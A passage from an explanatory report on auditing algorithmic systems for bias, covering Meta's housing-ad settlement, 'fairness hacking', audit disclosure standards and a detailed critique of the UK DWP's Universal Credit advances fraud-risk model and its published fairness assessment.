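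Oversight may become stronger. The ICO has audited face searches at Leicestershire Police and promised a report with lessons for every force (ICO, *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026). In November 2026 the government announced plans for a law on biometrics and facial recognition and an independent body with powers to monitor and enforce standards (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition*, 2026). William Webster, the commissioner who now oversees police use of biometrics, welcomed the plans but asked what oversight will mean in practice and whether the new body will have enough resources (*Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026).

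### Meta's housing adverts

In June 2022 the US Justice Department accused Meta, the owner of Facebook, of discriminating by race, sex and other traits in how it chose which users saw housing adverts. Meta settled, paid a penalty of $115,054, and agreed to change how it delivered these adverts.

The parties then agreed on a metric and targets. For each advert, Meta compared the people eligible to see it with the people who saw it. If women made up 50% of the eligible users but received 60% of the views, the variance was 10%. By the end of 2023, the variance had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of the covered adverts when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race. Guidehouse, an outside consultancy, checked the figures every four months, and the results were public.

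Meta therefore couldn't relax the target in response to complaints from advertisers, as the police chiefs could relax their cut-off when forces complained. But it agreed to these terms only under legal pressure, and they had weaknesses. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues point out that the metric counts views instead of people, so Meta could improve the figures by showing the same advert repeatedly to a few women. It could also meet the targets by showing housing adverts to fewer people overall. In tests with real adverts, Meta's system reduced the variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a given budget reached fewer people. An outside reviewer who checks only the agreed metric would miss this.

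### Choosing the figure that passes

An organisation that chooses its fairness metric after seeing the results can usually find one that looks good. In *Fairness Hacking* (2024), Meding and Hagendorff name this practice "fairness hacking" after "p-hacking", in which researchers rerun an analysis until something is statistically significant. They describe two forms of it. An organisation can search through metrics for one that makes a model look fair, or it can keep one metric and add or drop the traits that define the groups.

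The lender could do both and also choose a convenient period. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications a month from each of the first two groups and 1,000 from a third group, and approves half of the third group's.

| Choice | Figure that shows the gap | Figure that hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Impact ratio of 0.79 | No gap in true positive rates |
| Grouping | B compared with A, 0.79 | Everyone outside A compared with A, 0.84 |
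| Period | The whole year, 0.79 | The best month, about 0.85 |

Every figure in the last column would be accurate. The best month beats the annual figure through chance alone, and the lender would have about a 99% chance of at least one month above 0.8 in a year. An organisation can release misleading figures without intending to deceive, because an analyst will look for a mistake in an alarming result but may put a reassuring one straight into the report.

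A fairness figure can depend as much on the analyst's choices as on the model. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) studied models that predict who has public health insurance, and calculated fairness under many combinations of reasonable design and evaluation decisions. Results for a single model varied widely with the evaluation decisions. The researchers suggest running all the combinations and publishing the spread, so that readers can see whether a reported figure is typical.

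Organisations can guard against selective reporting by writing down the metrics, groups and period before looking at the data, then publishing all of the results. If an organisation later changes its method, it should report results from both the old and new methods for at least one period. This doesn't stop it from choosing a favourable metric at the start, so someone outside the organisation should have a say in the plan. It also doesn't stop an organisation from withholding the whole report, as some New York employers seem to have done with their audits.

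### What a report should contain

The usual template is the model card, a short document that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It describes a model's intended uses, the uses its developers advise against, the training and test data, and how well the model works for different groups. The original proposal asks for results by single traits and by combinations of traits. Developers' system cards for language models developed from model cards and are much longer, but they often leave those results out.

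Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, proposes a more demanding list, the Audit Disclosure Standard. It has nine fields and applies to audits that compare several models or fixes and recommend one, such as the lender's search through 100 versions of its model. The table shows what the lender might report, assuming, as in the earlier example, that half its applicants left the question about their group blank.

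| Field | What the lender would report |
|---|---|
| Candidates | All 100 versions, including near-duplicates |
| Selection rule | The highest impact ratio among versions that lose at most half a point of accuracy, and how it breaks ties |
| Identical candidates | Which versions make exactly the same decisions |
| Rerun baseline | How often the search picks another version when the lender repeats it with complete data |
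| Available group data | Half of applicants answered the question |
| Pattern of missing data | It approved 53% of those who answered and 47% of those who didn't |
| Gaps for combined traits | Results for women in B, as well as for B and for women |
| Worst-group accuracy | The lowest share of correct decisions in any group, next to the overall 80% |
| Identity of the worst-off group | Which group that is, and how often it changes between reruns |

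Tomar's main experiment shows why the rerun baseline matters. The audit recommended one of five methods for building or adjusting a model, on tasks that used US census survey data, such as predicting income. When Tomar hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the methods, the recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. It changed in 53.8% when Tomar reran the audit with complete data and a different random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices). The 37.3% figure alone is therefore not strong evidence that missing data make audits unreliable.

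The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because each rerun drew a different sample of people, whereas the comparisons with hidden labels used the same people throughout. The 53.8% therefore measures how much a whole audit varies, and a rerun on the same people would probably vary less. Tomar accepts that some of the tests with hidden labels might exceed that lower baseline. The experiment also kept everyone's race and sex for calculating the results, so it doesn't show that missing data don't change a bias figure, and New York's audits give good reason to think they do.

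Other fields guard against less obvious mistakes. When Tomar hid every label, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of comparisons, more than in the reruns. But without labels, three of the five methods produced the same model under different names. Counting that model once reduced the figure to 43.7%.

The fields about combined traits and worst-off groups would have revealed the drawback of one method, which set a separate cut-off for each group to equalise error rates. It narrowed the error-rate gap across combinations of race and sex by 8.7 points, but accuracy fell by 13.3 points, both overall and in the worst-off group. (On a measure that gives equal weight to both outcomes, the losses were 5.7 and 3.2 points respectively.) Readers who saw only the narrower gap would have mistaken levelling down for an improvement. Reporting which group is worst off also matters, though that group often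 changes. Among the cases in which this method appeared to harm a subgroup, the worst-off group differed from the original model's in 73.4%. Rerunning the original model alone changed the worst-off group in 58.4%.

Following the standard takes little extra work, since it needs one more run of the audit and no extra demographic data. Much of it overlaps with New York's rules, but Tomar knows of no existing standard that covers identical candidates, the rerun baseline or the identity of the worst-off group. Tomar hasn't yet tested whether regulators and other readers find the standard useful.

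Diakopoulos (2026) writes in *Auditing AI Behavior* that strong audits make clear which questions they leave out, which thresholds they use and how their data fall short. The lender's report on its live model should therefore also give the dates, the cut-off, the comparator group, the definition of a good borrower and the counts behind every rate. The lender should also say that it doesn't know how many refusals were mistakes.

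Diakopoulos also points out that an audit only produces information, and someone else has to act on it. The report should therefore name the person responsible for acting on the audit and record what they decided. A police report of this kind would have given the false-match rates for each group at both cut-offs, the fall in possible matches from 56% to 14%, and the name of whoever approved the return to the lower cut-off.

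## Reading a published bias report: a UK welfare fraud model

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who can't manage until their first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in the year to March 2025. A machine learning model scores requests for fraud risk, and staff review those it marks as high risk before approving or refusing them.

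DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025) assesses whether the model is fair. The department found "minimal concerns" of discrimination and decided to keep using the model, but to retrain it. The published tables are detailed enough to test that finding, and they don't support all of it.

### Referral ratios and correct-referral ratios

The department calculates two ratios for each group. The referral ratio is the share of the group's requests that the model marks as high risk, divided by the same share in a comparator group. This is an impact ratio for an unwanted outcome, so a figure above 1 means the group fares worse than the comparator. The correct-referral ratio compares how often referrals are correct in the two groups. The department counts a referral as correct if the employee then refuses the advance, so this is a ratio of positive predictive values.

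The comparator is the group with the most requests, which makes the ratios more stable. The choice of comparator affects which gaps look large. For age, the comparator is people aged 35 to 44. The correct-referral ratio for people aged 45 to 54 is 0.86 relative to that group, but would be 0.70 relative to people aged 25 to 34.

The department then applies two tests to each ratio. It calculates a 95% confidence interval and calls the difference statistically significant if the interval excludes 1. It calls the difference "notable" if the ratio is outside the range from 0.80 to 1.25. The lower limit is the four-fifths rule, and the upper limit is its reciprocal (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). The tables give only the results of these tests, without the intervals.

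### Missing answers

Universal Credit applicants can answer optional questions about their protected characteristics. The department analyses the answers only if at least 70% of people gave one, not counting "prefer not to say". Too few of the claimants whom the model referred had answered, so the department left this data out. It could still calculate age from dates of birth. Age is the only protected characteristic it says it tested, and the assessment has no results for sex, ethnicity or religion.

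The 70% rule guards against distortion from missing answers. But someone making a false claim has little reason to fill in an optional form, so the response rate among people the fraud model refers might fall below 70% every year, and the department would then never test the model for ethnic bias. It could instead have published the response rates and calculated how much the missing answers might shift each ratio, as Gerchick and colleagues did for New York's hiring audits.

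The department also analysed nationality, reported illness and whether the claim came from a couple. It says none of these is a protected characteristic or can stand in for one. This is misleading for nationality, because the Equality Act defines race to include it. The claim is reasonable for couples, who may not be married, and for illnesses too minor to count as disabilities.

### The results

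| Group | Comparator | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio | Department's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Consistent |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | Inconsistent |
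| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

Every difference is statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals. In its results section, the department calls the likelihood of a correct referral "equivalent" for UK and non-UK nationals, which fits the table. In its conclusion, however, it groups non-UK nationals with the older claimants, as people whose referrals are less likely to be correct.

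The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove equality, but later figures allow a rough check. Schofield, the department's top official, told Parliament that staff had refused about 7,000 of the model's referrals over three years, or about 2,300 a year. If a quarter of those refusals were for non-UK nationals, the interval would run from about 0.88 to 1.07 at its widest, well inside the department's band.

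The department advises caution about the figures for people aged 66 and over, who made up only 0.1% of cases. Most people that age can't claim Universal Credit, and those in the data are exceptions who qualify through a younger partner or moved from an older benefit. But 0.1% of roughly a million requests is about 1,000 people. At a ratio of 49, if the model referred 1% of the comparator group, it referred about 49% of these people, and chance would shift that figure by only about 3 points either way. The small sample makes the ratio less precise but doesn't explain why it is so high.

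### When two measures move together

The department calls a result "good" when both ratios are above 1 or both are below it. It reasons that the model should refer each group at a rate consistent with the rate of fraud in that group's requests. That aim is defensible, but the rule doesn't test it, because the correct-referral ratio measures fraud only among the requests the model referred.

Multiplying the two ratios gives a closer measure, because a group's referral rate times the share of those referrals that staff refuse is the share of all its requests that are referred and then refused. For couples, the product is 0.83 × 0.24 = 0.20, so staff confirmed fraud in couples' requests a fifth as often as in single people's, yet the model referred couples 83% as often. For non-UK nationals, the product is 2.20, close to the referral ratio of 2.27. The model therefore referred non-UK nationals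 roughly in proportion to the fraud that staff confirmed, but referred couples about four times too often by the same standard.

Referrals are proportional to confirmed fraud only when the correct-referral ratio is 1, a condition called predictive parity. By that criterion the nationality result passes and the couples result fails, the opposite of the department's reading. If ratios from 0.80 to 1.25 count as equal, the department's rule and predictive parity give different results for four of the eight groups. Under predictive parity, people aged 45 to 54 would also pass, and people who reported an illness would also fail.

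The rule fails because it uses only whether each ratio is above or below 1. It gives the same "good" reading to a group that the model refers slightly less often than the comparator but far less accurately, and to a group whose lower referral rate matches a lower rate of fraud. Worse treatment of a group could also turn its result "good". If staff became slightly more willing to refuse non-UK nationals, and the group's correct-referral ratio rose from 0.97 to 1.03, both ratios would be above 1. The department would then read the result as "good", although the model would still refer non-UK nationals more than twice as often.

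This failure shows that referrals of couples were much less useful, and the department should have investigated why. Instead, under its rule, the department classed the result as a sign that the model was working. The failure doesn't prove that the model applied a stricter standard to couples, because using the same cut-off for every group can still produce unequal predictive values.

### The rates behind the ratios

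The tables give no counts or underlying rates, but readers can work out some limits from the ratios because no group's rate can exceed 100%. If the model referred people aged 66 and over at 49.24 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44, it referred at most about 2% of the younger group's requests. Similarly, at most a quarter of the referrals of couples were correct, so at least three-quarters of the couples' requests that staff reviewed were not refused. Fewer than half of the referrals were correct for people aged 55 to 65, and fewer than one in five were correct for people aged 66 and over.

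If the scores were accurate for every age group, that last limit would also mean that the cut-off was below 20%, because every referred request would have a chance of fraud at or above the cut-off. The department hasn't published the cut-off, but if it is higher than that, the model overestimates the risk of fraud among older claimants.

The missing rates matter most for estimating how many honest people the model sends for checks. Suppose the model refers 2% of single people's requests and half of those referrals are correct. For 100,000 requests of each kind, the published ratios give these results.

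| | Single claimants | Couples |
|---|---|---|
| Referred | 2,000 | 1,660 |
| Referred and refused | 1,000 | 199 |
| Referred and approved | 1,000 | 1,461 |

Staff would check and approve 46% more requests from couples than from single people, even though the model referred fewer couples. If only 10% of single people's referrals were correct, the same ratios would give 1,800 of these needless checks for single people and 1,620 for couples. Couples have more needless checks whenever more than about 21% of single people's referrals are correct. The department knows whether the true figure is above that level, but readers of its report can't tell.

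For non-UK nationals, the answer doesn't depend on the hidden rates. The model refers them 2.27 times as often as UK nationals and is no more accurate when it does, so their requests are at least 2.27 times as likely to go through a check that ends in approval. Someone who judges fairness by who bears the burden of mistakes would object to the nationality result, even though it satisfies predictive parity. COMPAS, the US reoffending score, led to the same kind of dispute.

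### Who decides that a referral was correct

The outcome label in this assessment is an employee's decision. The department describes refused requests as "confirmed to be fraudulent", but a refusal shows only that an employee decided not to pay. If staff are harder on one group, its referrals will look more accurate than they are. Suppose the model refers 100 UK nationals, of whom 30 are committing fraud, and 100 non-UK nationals, of whom 20 are. If staff catch all the fraud and also wrongly refuse 10 honest non-UK nationals, they refuse 30 people in each group. The correct-referral ratio would be 1.00, and the assessment would show neither the higher rate of mistaken referrals among non-UK nationals nor the wrongful refusals.

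The department doesn't tell the employee that the model made the referral or what the risk score was, and it mixes in randomly chosen low-risk requests. Both precautions should stop staff from assuming that every request they see is suspect, but they don't correct for an employee's own assumptions about, say, foreign documents. Those assumptions can also enter the model, since it learns from the outcomes of past requests.

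The randomly chosen low-risk requests could also fill the largest gap in the assessment, because they show how often the model misses fraud. A lender could learn about refused applicants in the same way, by approving a few of them at random. If the department split the results by group, it could estimate true and false positive rates for each one. The only figure it has published from this exercise is that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample.

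Even the figure of 2.9 is hard to interpret. The department says that the sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample were high-risk requests, its fraud rate would be at least half that of the high-risk group, so the model could be at most twice as effective. The department may mean that it drew the same percentage from each pool, which would make 2.9 possible. It could settle this by publishing the two refusal rates.

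### "Minimal concerns" and the critics

The department bases its conclusion more on its safeguards than on its ratios. A person makes every decision, and claimants who are refused can apply again. When staff approve a referred request, the median delay is one day. This is a reasonable argument that most needless checks do little harm. But a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases take, which matters to someone who needs the money for food. The assessment also counts every refusal as correct, so it can't detect when an honest claimant is refused, the most serious mistake.

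The department wrote that, for age, "the model is not working as effectively as we would expect". Age was the only protected characteristic it says it tested, so this result is hard to reconcile with a conclusion of minimal concern. The evidence justified a narrower conclusion: the average delay is short, the model works badly for people over 55, and its effects by ethnicity and sex are unknown.

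The model's benefits also look smaller than the assessment suggests. The department credited it with helping to more than halve advances fraud. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, put its direct savings at less than £5.0 million over three years, or about £700 for each refusal, and attributed a much larger effect to the department's controls as a whole. The department doesn't formally check a random sample of requests to measure exactly how many are fraudulent, so it infers total fraud from wider statistics, and estimates it at between zero and £60 million for 2024 to 2025. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the department didn't say whether the savings had exceeded the model's cost. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told a sister publication of Trendall's outlet that the small savings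 raise questions about whether the model is proportionate.

Amnesty International, which Trendall also quotes, objects that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The objection fits the missing data on ethnicity, although the department could do more with the answers it has. The campaign group Big Brother Watch goes further in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, calling the model "riddled with algorithmic bias" and urging the government to halt any tool with unexplained bias. Statistically significant differences alone don't justify that description, because with so many requests even the small gap for people aged 25 to 34 is significant. The case for a halt is stronger for older claimants, whom the model refers more often and less accurately.

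The department promised to retrain the model and then repeat the analysis. Retraining could help if the model learned from outdated patterns of fraud. But the department's stated goal is to reduce inconsistencies between the two ratios, and under its rule the results for couples and people with an illness are already consistent. A retrained model could therefore meet that goal without improving for either group.

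### From an information request to a classified briefing

The published assessment followed years of pressure. According to the Public Law Project, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had criticised the department for not doing enough to understand the impact of its machine learning. The department promised in response to publish its fairness analyses, but told the committee it didn't want to give further detail on how it would prevent unfair effects.

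The charity then used a freedom of information request to obtain an 11-page internal analysis from February 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the department found significant gaps in both referrals and outcomes for every trait it analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department redacted which groups fared worse, saying this would stop people gaming the system. The analysis called these traits protected characteristics, but the 2025 assessment kept that label only for age. The 2024 analysis also promised further assessments every quarter and found no "immediate concerns" of unfair treatment.

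The July 2025 publication was a large improvement because it gave the direction and size of each gap. It also weakens the department's earlier argument for secrecy, since it contains the kind of detail the department had said would help fraudsters.

In December 2025 the department added the model to the government's public register of algorithms. It withheld 17 fields from the entry, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, under the exemption for information that could hamper crime prevention. These include the version number and a description of how complete and representative the training data are. It is hard to see how either would help a fraudster, and the description bears directly on bias. Selman pointed out to Trendall's colleagues that people can appeal when an information request is refused, but not when a field in the register is left blank.

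The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for the rights that EU citizens in Britain kept after Brexit, looked into the model because of concerns about nationality. It closed the case in August 2026 without further action. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA explains that classified information from the department, which could not be published, had assured it that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model.

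That assurance addresses only part of the concern about the public figures. A model can ignore nationality and still refer non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, because other details of a claim differ between the groups. The watchdog also concluded that EU citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage. It may have had good evidence, since EU citizens are only some of the non-UK nationals in the data and could have a lower referral rate. A published ratio for EU citizens would have let others check that conclusion.

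No later fairness assessment appears to be public, so published figures don't show whether retraining narrowed the gaps. According to Trendall's publication, an "effectiveness assessment" due in 2026 was expected to describe the changes. The listing for DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) shows that the department wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about such an assessment on July 10, 2026, and that the committee published the letter on September 3.

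In October an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals the department had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures. It said that the department doesn't use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The department may have said this because it doesn't count a check before payment as an investigation. The reply doesn't mention the advances model, so it doesn't show whether the model is still in use.

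A month later the department was testing another AI model to help choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department again said that staff would make all the decisions. Big Brother Watch reports that the review programme is due to cover more than two million people by the end of the decade.
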